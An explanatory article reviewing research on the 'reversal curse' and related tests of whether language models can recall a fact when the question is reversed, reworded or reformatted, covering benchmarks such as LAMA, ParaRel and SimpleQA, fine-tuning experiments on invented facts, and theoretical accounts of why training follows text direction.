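# Testing what language models know by reversing and rephrasing questions

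## Asking for one fact in several forms

A language model is a neural network that picks up many facts as it learns to predict words from large amounts of text, and people now use chatbots built on such models to look things up. Researchers measure this knowledge by asking questions and marking the answers. But a model can get a question right and then miss the same fact when the tester reverses the question, rewords it, or changes its format. Several families of tests therefore ask for one fact in more than one form and compare the answers, to find out whether the first right answer reflected knowledge the model can use in general or only a fit with one phrasing.

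### Training, prompts and weights

Most current chat models are autoregressive, which means that they learn to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. An autoregressive model assigns a text of $N$ tokens the probability

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. Take the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club". Once the model has processed the words up to "at the", training raises the probability of "Boardwalk". Nothing in the sentence trains the opposite step, since the name of the band comes before any mention of the club.

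Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the software picks at random according to those probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a single wrong answer proves little. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers to every question and gave a model credit only if more than half of the answers they could grade were right.

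A model's parametric knowledge is what it can use from its weights alone. Information in the prompt is in context, and models handle it quite differently. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using short descriptions of invented celebrities. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of texts) on sentences that gave the name before the description. Then they supplied the description and scored four candidate names. The fine-tuned model got almost none right, while a model with all the sentences in its prompt got nearly all right. Blind guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names that had ended other training sentences, so its near-zero score reflects this bias as well as a failure to connect the description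 to the name. When the invented facts belonged to a larger structure of categories and properties, however, fine-tuning produced reversals at a rate above chance, perhaps because neighbouring facts offered another way to reach the answer.

A test of parametric knowledge must not give the model documents or search tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes one such test. It uses only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, so the facts were probably in the model's training data.

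### What a single score leaves out

A standard benchmark has one question for each fact. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced a widely used one, SimpleQA, with 4,326 short questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000, including one about which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. A second language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts 800 of the 1,000 questions and gets 600 right has percentages of 60% and 75%, and a score of 66.7.

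Part of the pruning removed questions that were too similar. The original set had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and it makes sense to limit such a cluster's effect on the average. But as a result, the set normally asks for a fact in only one wording, direction and format.

An average over such items cannot show whether a model would still answer correctly if a question changed form. For example, two models could each be asked for the same ten facts in two ways. One model gets the same six facts right both ways. The other also gets six right each way, but it gets only two facts right both ways. Both models score 60% on either set of questions, so a tester who uses only one set cannot tell them apart. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) likewise criticizes current benchmarks because overall accuracy can mask instability.

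### Direction, wording, format and content

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Oasis, played their first gig at, the Boardwalk club). Calderon and colleagues take their facts from Wikipedia passages and treat whichever entity comes first in the passage as the subject. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. If the passage had mentioned the club first, the labels would be swapped. The labels therefore depend on the order in one passage, and a model's training data may well contain the same fact elsewhere in the other order.

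A tester can change four things: the direction of the question, its wording, the format of the answer, and the content of the problem.

| Change | First question | Changed question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | At which club did Oasis play their first gig? | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | The Boardwalk, then Oasis |
| Wording | At which club did Oasis play their first gig? | Where did Oasis play their first show? | The Boardwalk both times |
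| Format | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | The same question with a choice of Blur, Oasis, Pulp and Suede | Oasis both times |
| Content | Three boxes hold four pens each. How many pens are there? | Five boxes hold four pens each. How many pens are there? | 12, then 20 |

Changing a question's format usually means moving from recall, where the model produces the answer unaided, to recognition, where it picks the answer from a list. With four options, a model that guesses blindly is right a quarter of the time. Testers mostly use changed problems, called variants, to catch a model that has memorised a published problem and its solution. A model can memorise them because of contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies of them in the training data.

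A question's direction, wording and format are hard to change separately. Reversing a question also rewords it, and a multiple-choice list puts the answer in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues therefore write two versions of each question in each direction, one close to the wording of the source and one closer to ordinary speech, and then a multiple-choice form of each of the four. This lets them compare directions while keeping the wording about equally close to the source text.

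### Answers that should stay and answers that should change

Changing a question's wording or format should not change the correct answer, but changing its content may. If the pens belong to Omar instead of Sara, there are still 12 of them, but adding two more boxes makes 20. Reversal is an awkward case because it changes the correct answer but not the underlying fact.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built this distinction into CheckList, a method for testing language software that they adapted from software engineering. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and checks whether it does. In a directional test, the change should move the output in a known direction. They tried both on commercial programs that rate the sentiment of tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", changed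 the rating from Google's program in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." should never make a rating more favourable, but the same program's rating rose by more than the permitted margin in 34.6% of cases. Neither test needs an answer key, because the tester only compares outputs with one another.

A program that answers "London" to every question passes every invariance test. Agreement between answers is therefore little evidence that a model knows a fact, unless we also check that the answers are right or include some directional tests that such a program would fail.

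### Three explanations of a changed answer

Suppose a model correctly names the Boardwalk when asked the direct question but names the wrong band when asked the reverse. It may never have stored the fact during training, and may have guessed a Manchester club correctly and then a band incorrectly. Or its weights may hold the fact, but the reverse question fails to bring it out. Calderon and colleagues call these cases empty shelves and lost keys, respectively. An accuracy score records the same error for both, but the remedies differ. According to them, missing facts require larger models or wider training data, while unreachable facts require later training that helps a model use what it has stored.

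The two questions may also not have been equivalent, in which case the test is flawed. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the film *There's Still Tomorrow*. "At which event did it premiere?" has one answer, the 18th Rome Film Festival, but "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" may have many, so a model that names a different film is not necessarily wrong. They repaired the question by adding the director's name, Paola Cortellesi, which makes it fair but also gives the model a clue that the direct question did not contain. Such repairs often fail. When the researchers checked whether each direct question and its reverse formed a valid and non-trivial pair, they discarded 31.5% of the facts that had reached that stage.

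For many relations, reversing the question gives it several correct answers. Many people are born in the same city, for example, though each has only one birthplace. For this reason, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested consistency only from subject to object in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Rewording can cause a similar problem when a relation has several correct objects. One model they tested named Greece as a neighbour of Albania under one wording and Kosovo under another. Both answers are correct, so they excluded such relations from their consistency score.

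### From LAMA to ParaRel

Much of this work descends from LAMA, a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They turned facts from Wikidata and other sources into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. Their strongest model was BERT-large, which learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides and so is not autoregressive. It got 32.3% right on the largest set of facts, and 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital cities. Since they had written only one template per relation, and another template sometimes worked better, they regarded the scores as a lower bound on what the models knew. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", where "Obama worked as a ___"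 might get the right answer more reliably. A template can also make a model seem to know more than it does. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) created negated LAMA by inserting "not" into the same sentences, which ought to change the answer. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and on relations with one correct object its first choice stayed the same in 45% of cases. They concluded that the models mostly relied on which words occur together and ignored the negation. They also tested BERT-large on facts of the same type that it had answered correctly, this time with a word added in front of the sentence. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the word was random, and by 60 when it was a wrong answer that the model had already ranked high.

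CheckList followed in 2020, and a year later Elazar and colleagues measured directly how wording affects factual answers. Their set, ParaRel, extends LAMA to 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, for instance "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". For a fact with $n$ patterns, they compare the model's answers on all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and report the share that agree. With five patterns, if one answer differs from four matching ones, only 6 of 10 pairs agree. BERT-large scored 61.1%, even though it had to choose from a restricted list of candidates. It gave the correct answer under LAMA's original wording for 48.1% of facts, under at least one wording for 65.7%, and under every wording for 29.5%. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was perfectly consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, far fewer than current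 systems, so its figures don't show how much wording matters for them. LAMA and ParaRel also asked only for the object of each fact. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues studied the effect of direction by training models on statements of the form "A is B", and found that the models could not produce A from B.

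## Training models on invented facts in one direction

A tester rarely knows what a model saw in training about a real fact. A chatbot may name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son because its training data had many sentences in one order and hardly any in the other, but outsiders cannot count them. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 such questions about celebrities and their parents, and they treat the results as tentative for this reason. Invented facts avoid this problem because the model can learn about a made-up person only from the tester's documents, and the tester decides what comes first in each sentence. A model that answers the reverse question correctly has either generalised or guessed, and the tester can easily work out how often a guess would succeed.

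### Thirty facts in each order

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to write pairs of names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They meant each description to fit only one person, so that the reverse question would have a single correct answer.

They then divided the pairs at random into three sets of 30. In the first set, the name always came before the description. In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, but never in the same document. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents. The researchers did not test the model on the third set. They included it to show the model that such facts can appear in either order, a pattern it could in principle apply to the other two sets.

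They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model family from 2020, on all of these documents together. For each one-way fact they kept back ten prompts, some of them questions and some unfinished sentences, with wordings that did not occur in training. The model always chose its most probable next token, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got these scores:

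| Order in training | Direct question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Part of the difference between 50.0% and 96.7% comes from the marking, because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The marking cannot explain the right-hand column, because the gap depended on the training order. A model that had learned the composer's name from the description could almost never give the description from the name, while a model trained in the opposite order did better at giving the description from the name than the name from the description.

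A score of zero could still hide some learning. If training had made the right name a thousand times more probable, from one in a billion to one in a million, the model would still print a different name. The researchers therefore looked at the probabilities themselves. For each name-first fact $i$, they took the ten held-out prompts $q_{i1}, \dots, q_{i10}$ that contain the description, and compared the correct name $n_i$ with a random name $n'_i$ from the training set. Their comparison amounts to calculating

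$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left[\log p(n_i \mid q_{ik}) - \log p(n'_i \mid q_{ik})\right]$$

for all 30 facts. If the model had learned anything about the reverse direction, $\Delta_i$ should be above zero on average. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. In none of the 12 runs did a paired t-test, which compares averages, find a significant difference, and neither did a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. The lowest p-value was 0.07. In 11 of the 12 runs the random name was actually slightly ahead. In one run of the largest model, for example, the correct names averaged −10.47 and the random ones −10.28.

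That small deficit may come from how the random names were chosen. Some could have come from the sets in which names end the sentence, and training would have made those names more probable after any prompt. If so, the comparison is slightly biased against the correct name and could mask a very small gain.

### Attempts to make the reversal work

A negative result may only mean that the experimenters chose bad settings, so Berglund and colleagues tried many. They trained the smallest GPT-3 with 20 combinations of learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how many documents go into each step). They also tried 12 combinations on a 7-billion-parameter model from Llama-1, a family that Meta released in 2023. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout. The researchers had also included the paraphrases and the two-way facts in the training data to improve reverse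 accuracy.

More data did not help either. An enlarged set had 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases per fact, for 40,000 documents in all. The smallest GPT-3, trained once on this set, correctly answered 99.9% of the direct questions about description-first facts, but none of the reverse questions about either kind of fact. It answered only 9.8% of the direct questions about name-first facts, possibly because the greater variety of phrasings made an exact match less likely.

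They also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short string of artificial inputs placed before the text. This experiment covered only one name-first fact, but its comparison was cleaner. The researchers measured how well the Llama model predicted the name after the correct description and after descriptions of other people. Because the name was the same in both cases, a general preference for some names could not affect the comparison. Over ten runs, the model predicted the name equally well in both cases, so it had not linked the description to the name.

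A further experiment used instructions instead of facts about people. The researchers wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One version of the training data put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), while the other put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of carrying out the instruction. The models were then tested on the other 100 questions, for which they had seen only the instructions. Llama-1 models of three sizes, up to 30 billion parameters, scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first and below 7% when they had put the answer first. Even the lower scores probably overstate what the models learned, because a model can sometimes be right by giving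 an answer it saw in training that suits the topic of the question.

### Models trained from scratch

GPT-3 and Llama had already learned from a large part of the internet before they were trained on facts about Daphne Barrington. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which appeared within days of the work by Berglund and colleagues, avoided this by starting with untrained networks and using only biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and had one sentence for each of six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer, and the employer's city. One began, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

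To teach the models what a reverse question is, the researchers included reverse questions and answers about half of the people in the training data, along with biographies of everyone. They then tested the models on the other half. The ten kinds of question ranged from "Give me the full name of the person born on October 2, 1996" to one that listed every attribute and asked only for a first name. Several people may share a birth date, so the shorter questions do not always have a single answer, though the longest almost always does.

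Accuracy was close to zero on all ten, whether the questions came after the biographies, in a separate round of fine-tuning, or were mixed with them from the beginning. It was still close to zero when each person had five differently worded biographies, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. The models had stored the facts in these biographies, because they correctly answered more than 96.6% of direct questions about people whose questions they had not seen. With one biography per person and fine-tuning afterwards, they answered only 9.7% correctly, so varying the wording greatly improved accuracy on direct questions but not on reverse ones.

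Allen-Zhu and Li then moved the name to a later sentence or to the end of the biography ("The person's name is Anya Briar Forger"), and accuracy on the same questions rose. This control shows that the questions were not too hard and the networks were not too small. The pattern also held for other network designs, larger models, and populations of up to five million people.

The order of facts in the training data affected direct questions too. In one version of the data, the employer always came before the employer's city. When asked for both, a model answered almost perfectly if it had to give the employer first and much worse if it had to give the city first, even though each employer had only one city. Some models that could give a person's full birth date failed when asked for only the year, which comes last in the American format. They apparently had to produce the month and day first.

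Models had similar trouble using stored facts in other ways. The researchers took a model that could recall nearly every birth date and trained it on 10,000 people to say whether someone's birth month was even. On new people it was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that had learned to write down the month before answering was right 94.2% of the time. Text that a model generates before its final answer is now usually called thinking. It helps here because the model can recall the month in the trained direction and then use the month it has written to answer.

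### The same statement in the prompt

The models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put one invented fact into GPT-3's prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for it the other way round. Every size of the model scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% on facts with the description first. The same models had scored about zero after training on the same kind of sentence. They had the grammar and logic that the task needs, so the failure concerns what training puts into the weights.

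In the test by Lampinen and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, got the near-perfect score reported earlier with the whole set of celebrity documents in its prompt. It therefore had to find one fact among many, as a fine-tuned model does, which is harder than copying a name out of a single sentence. A version with no access to the documents scored about as well as chance, so the facts had not leaked into its earlier training.

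In another test, Lampinen and colleagues used 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and repeated each in ten training documents. The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Putting the documents in the prompt again beat fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. They suspected that the nonsense words made the task harder, and when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model also did considerably worse at finding the right celebrity in its prompt. On some kinds of inference, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, though their example is drawing a conclusion from two premises, not reversal.

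### Showing the candidate answers

A fine-tuned model might make the inference but not state it. Berglund and colleagues concede this, because training teaches a model to predict what people write, and people may not write everything that follows from a text. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the same invented facts in two formats. They fine-tuned eight chat models on the name-first and description-first sets together, leaving out the two-way facts, then asked each question once as an open question and once with four options, where guessing would give 25%. The wrong options came from the same set as the fact, so all four names or descriptions had held the same position in training. The score for open questions is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's response, so a response can score a few percentage points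 from common words alone.

The table gives the results for three of the models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Mistral. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Order in training | Open, direct | Open, reverse | Four options, direct | Four options, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Name first | 91.5 | 0.6 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
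| Llama 3 70B | Name first | 94.8 | 3.3 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Description first | 94.2 | 5.8 | 22.3 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Description first | 86.1 | 4.9 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Description first | 95.8 | 5.5 | 26.7 | 24.1 |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse. For name-first facts, Llama 3 8B could almost never produce the name from the description, but it picked the right name out of four options in 78.3% of cases. For description-first facts, such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", Llama 3 70B almost always produced the right name in open questions but did little better than guessing when it had to choose from four names.

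To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The fact usually began with a person's name, even when the question had supplied a description. With Llama 2 13B, between 89% and 100% of the facts did, depending on the set and the question. Starting with the name works well for facts that put the name first in training, because the model learned to go from that name to the description. It works poorly for description-first facts, where the model learned only the opposite direction. When Llama 2 13B was asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", with the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne, among the options, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him.

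Training for 20 rounds instead of three left the description-first scores at about chance. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people to the training data helped only with questions about those people. The difference between name-first and description-first training persisted when the researchers gave the celebrities names as long as their descriptions, so the shortness of names did not cause it. They found the same difference with invented novels, where the models could use a fact in multiple-choice questions only if the title had come before the plot. They suspect that the difference comes from ordinary text. In a sample of Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, 76.9% had a name as the subject.

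Lin and colleagues take the name-first results as evidence that models do grasp that the name and the description belong to the same person. They argue that if the models had only learned which phrases occur together, this would have helped equally with the description-first facts, and it did not. This is a good argument, but a more modest explanation is still possible. A model that sees four names can recall the description that goes with each, in the direction it learned, and choose the name that fits the question. This would explain both halves of the table without any reversal, and it matches what the models wrote before choosing.

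It also helps explain why the fine-tuned model of Lampinen and colleagues failed with four candidate names. They scored the names without showing them to the model, which still tests recall. The two teams also used different models and chose their wrong names differently, so the test format may not fully explain the different results.

### Does fine-tuning stand in for pretraining?

Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences about imaginary celebrities reproduces those conditions poorly. Each document contains only one fact, each fact is repeated in many similar sentences, and the model has already learned ways of handling unfamiliar names before fine-tuning begins. Berglund and colleagues list both the fine-tuning and the synthetic facts as limitations, and say that pretraining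 a model for the experiment would have been too expensive.

They have several answers. They had arranged the data to make reversal easier than usual, and reversal still failed. Allen-Zhu and Li got the same result from models trained from scratch, which had no earlier training to overcome. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues also estimated how much individual training documents had influenced particular outputs of ordinary pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a prompt contained A and the output was B, documents with A before B had far more influence than documents with B before A, which seemed only to make B more likely in general. The method relies on a chain of approximations, and the models were private, but the method does not involve fine-tuning on invented facts.

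Together, these answers make it unlikely that the failure is an artifact of fine-tuning. They are much weaker evidence of how often the failure affects real facts. Pretraining data is so large that it probably contains most useful facts in both orders, and a model that has learned each order separately will appear able to reverse them. Berglund and colleagues make this point, and expect the failure to appear mainly with facts that people seldom write down.

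### Facts that belong together

The invented facts are also unusual because nothing connects them. Allen-Zhu and Li drew every attribute at random, apart from the employer's city, so no other fact about the world could lead a model back to Anya Briar Forger. They concluded from such data that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", but later work suggests that this is too strong.

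Lampinen and colleagues built a more realistic set of facts from 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations. They replaced the words with nonsense (dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes") and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. A model that had learned that gruds are a type of abmes then had to recognise that abmes include gruds. The wrong answers were terms that had the same relation to something else in the articles, so the model could not succeed just by choosing words that often follow the relation. As reported earlier, fine-tuning alone led to some successful reversals on this test. The researchers suggest that this may happen indirectly. For example, if a model learns that birds include eagles, and elsewhere that eagles have wings, the wings may help to lead it from eagles back to birds. The model still did substantially better with the articles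 in its prompt.

In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on synthetic knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by relations. Some of these models could infer reverse facts they had never seen. A network that learns from text in one direction therefore does not always fail at this, and whether it does depends partly on what else the training data contains.

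### Newer replications

The basic result has held up on isolated facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model with a billion parameters on facts in one order, and it scored close to zero on the reverse. With additional training data they designed, the same model reached 50%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods on four sets of reversal tests. They found that a model could answer in reverse only if its training had at some point required it to predict the entity that the fact starts from, such as Oasis in the earlier example.

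These experiments provide little direct evidence about the largest current systems, which few outsiders can train. A model with a billion parameters is tiny by today's standards, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is two years old. Lampinen and colleagues also did not test models that produce thinking before they answer, leaving that to future work. Such a model might compensate for a missing reverse link by listing names until one led to the right description, much as the models in the multiple-choice tests seem to have done.

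## Why learning follows the direction of the text

The failure to reverse isolated facts follows quite directly from what training asks of a model. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted each token. Suppose a document states that A is B, where A and B are single tokens, and ignore the word "is". The loss on this document is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(A) - \log p(B \mid A).$$

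When a training document consists of A followed by B, reducing the loss makes A more probable at the start of a document and B more probable after A. The loss does not include the probability of A given B.

The rules of probability do connect the two directions. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{\sum_{A'} p(B \mid A')\,p(A')},$$

so a model that has learned the sentence perfectly has, in a sense, all the information that the reverse question needs. But to use the formula it would have to go through every name $A'$ and check how strongly each one leads to B. A network asked to continue a sentence about B does nothing of the kind. It computes the next token from the weights that process B as an input, and training on "A is B" may never have touched them.

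### A model with sixteen weights

Take a toy model with only four tokens: two people, Daphne and Uriah, and two works, *Journey* and *Melodies*. Its training text contains two facts, "Daphne *Journey*" and "Uriah *Melodies*". The weights form a table $W$ with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token, and

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(W_{xy})}{\sum_z \exp(W_{xz})}.$$

All sixteen weights start at zero, so after any token each of the four has a probability of 25%. Leaving out the first token of each fact, the loss is $-\log p(\textit{Journey} \mid \text{Daphne}) - \log p(\textit{Melodies} \mid \text{Uriah})$. In a person's row, its slope with respect to each weight is

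$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{xy}} = p(y \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is the correct next token}],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. In the rows for the two works the slope is zero, since the loss contains no prediction made from either of them. A training step subtracts the slope, multiplied by a learning rate, from each weight. With a learning rate of 1, the first step produces this table:

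| Current token | Daphne next | Uriah next | *Journey* next | *Melodies* next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Uriah | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| *Journey* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Melodies* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of *Journey* after Daphne has risen from 25% to 47.5%. A second step raises it to 64.6%, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. After *Journey*, however, the model still gives every token 25%, and more training on these two facts will never change that. The reverse questions depend on the four cells at the bottom left, which would change only if the model trained on text that puts the works first.

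*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that includes the table as a special case. Real networks represent each token by an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers, and use the same weights for all tokens rather than a separate weight for every pair. In the paper's model, the score of token $y$ after token $x$ is $x^\top \Theta y$, where $x$ and $y$ are now embeddings and $\Theta$ is one shared matrix. If two embeddings overlap, a training step that raises one score will shift others too, so learning one direction could in principle help with the other.

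They also gave their model a fair chance to learn the general rule. Its training data consisted of $n$ pairs, such as authors and their books, with all but one of the pairs in both orders. They then followed the loss on the missing reverse, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}$, as training went on, and proved that for any small $\epsilon$, if the embeddings are random, fixed and long enough, then with high probability

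$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(0)} \geq \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(t)}{\mathcal{L}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

at every time $t$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, training can cut the ordinary loss to a thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss keeps at least 93% of its own. The reason is that long random lists of numbers hardly overlap, so the shared matrix behaves much like the table above. Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry. They found the same effect in a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) under further assumptions, and checked it by experiment in deeper ones.

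A loss that treated both directions alike would avoid the problem, but they point out that it would also teach a model trained on "John is tall" to write "tall is John". Their analysis also predicts a related failure. A model that has learned "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate texts should struggle to go straight from A to C, because no text has strengthened that link.

The weak point is the assumption that embeddings are random and fixed, which means that entities have nothing in common, as with the invented celebrities. In ordinary training, embeddings change, and related entities end up with related embeddings. This may be why Lampinen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues saw some successful reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure.

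### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues prove a similar negative result for a one-layer transformer, then show how to avoid it. Their model receives an entity and a relation, such as Alice and "husband", and must output Bob. The theorem relies on several simplifications. The attention mechanism, which normally sets how much each input token counts, is fixed so that the entity and relation count equally. The embeddings of different entities do not overlap. The embedding of the reverse relation is exactly the negative of the forward one, so "wife" is minus "husband".

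Many weight matrices would fit such training data. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used above, tends in this kind of network towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which roughly means the simplest one that separates right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. Ma and colleagues assume that there is only one such matrix. With forward data alone, they prove that when it receives Bob and "wife",

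$$\text{score}(\text{Alice}) - \text{score}(a') = 0$$

for every other wife $a'$. They describe the block of weights that leads from husbands to wives as zero, as in the toy table. Equal values throughout the block would be enough for the failure, because the model would still have no reason to prefer Alice.

Their remedy is to add sentences that give no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these an identity bridge, and prove that with them Alice gets the highest score of all entities as Bob's wife. The model has two lists of numbers for each entity, one for its role as an input ($v$) and one for its role as an output ($o$), and the entity's part of the score is the product $o_y \cdot v_x$. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob pulls $o_{\text{Bob}}$ towards $v_{\text{Alice}}$. Without the bridge, nothing moves $v_{\text{Bob}}$, since Bob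 never appears as an input. The two identity sentences pull $o_{\text{Alice}}$ towards $v_{\text{Alice}}$ and $v_{\text{Bob}}$ towards $o_{\text{Bob}}$. All four then point in similar directions, so $o_{\text{Alice}} \cdot v_{\text{Bob}}$ becomes positive even though no example has Bob as the input and Alice as the output. Bob also scores well as an output for Bob, but the relation's part of the score puts Alice ahead. Training on "husband" teaches the model to score husbands above wives, and "wife" is assumed to be the negative of "husband", so it scores wives above husbands.

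In a one-layer transformer with ten pairs, the model got every reverse question right with the bridge and made no progress without it. The results with a real language model are more mixed. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 random couples and, in a separate experiment, on 100 random parent-child pairs. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. They had to rewrite it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times to reach the 50% reported earlier. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights throughout training. It was 12% at a value of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

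The length of the names mattered even more. When the names were single-token numbers, accuracy was close to 100%, but it fell to 10% with three-token names like "Catalina". The models also tended to answer "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob". They could have learned this from the rewritten bridge sentences, where the name after "the wife of" is the correct answer.

Ma and colleagues present the method as the first to work without reversed training data or a changed training procedure. This is literally true, in that Bob's name never comes before Alice's in any training document. But "Alice's husband" refers to Bob, and a model that has learned that connection may resolve the reference before it predicts "Alice". Its training would then include something very close to the reverse question.

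### Other explanations

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem in more general terms. A text of $D$ tokens can be predicted in $D!$ different orders, where each token depends on those already revealed. Three tokens, for example, allow six orders. In a consistent model, the predictions in any order $\sigma$ should multiply to the same probability for the whole text as those in the training order $\sigma_0$. A model suffers from the factorization curse if for some order

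$$\prod_t p(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}) \neq \prod_t p(x_{\sigma_0(t)} \mid x_{\sigma_0(<t)}).$$

Reversal is then one case among many. A model that has memorised a database of footballers, in which each name comes before the player's nationality and position, may still invent names when asked for players of a given nationality and position. Kitouni and colleagues attribute such failures to the training objective, and their account is compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, who study what the objective does to the weights. Kitouni and colleagues add that training on text with every token in reverse order should not help with names of several tokens. Someone who asks who composed "Abyssal Melodies" wants "Uriah" and then "Hawthorne", but the reversed text puts "Hawthorne" first.

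The influence estimates mentioned earlier come from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In one test, Grosse and colleagues used an invented politician, Zorald Pfaff, the first President of the Republic of Astrobia. A document that gave his name before his office had some influence on a prompt that gave the office and needed the name. But the influence stayed the same when they deleted the office from the document, so it must have come from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. Berglund and colleagues note that for a prompt asking for a translation from English into Mandarin, documents with the Mandarin first had far less influence than documents with the English first. These findings agree with the loss argument, but they give little reason to prefer any one of the more detailed explanations.

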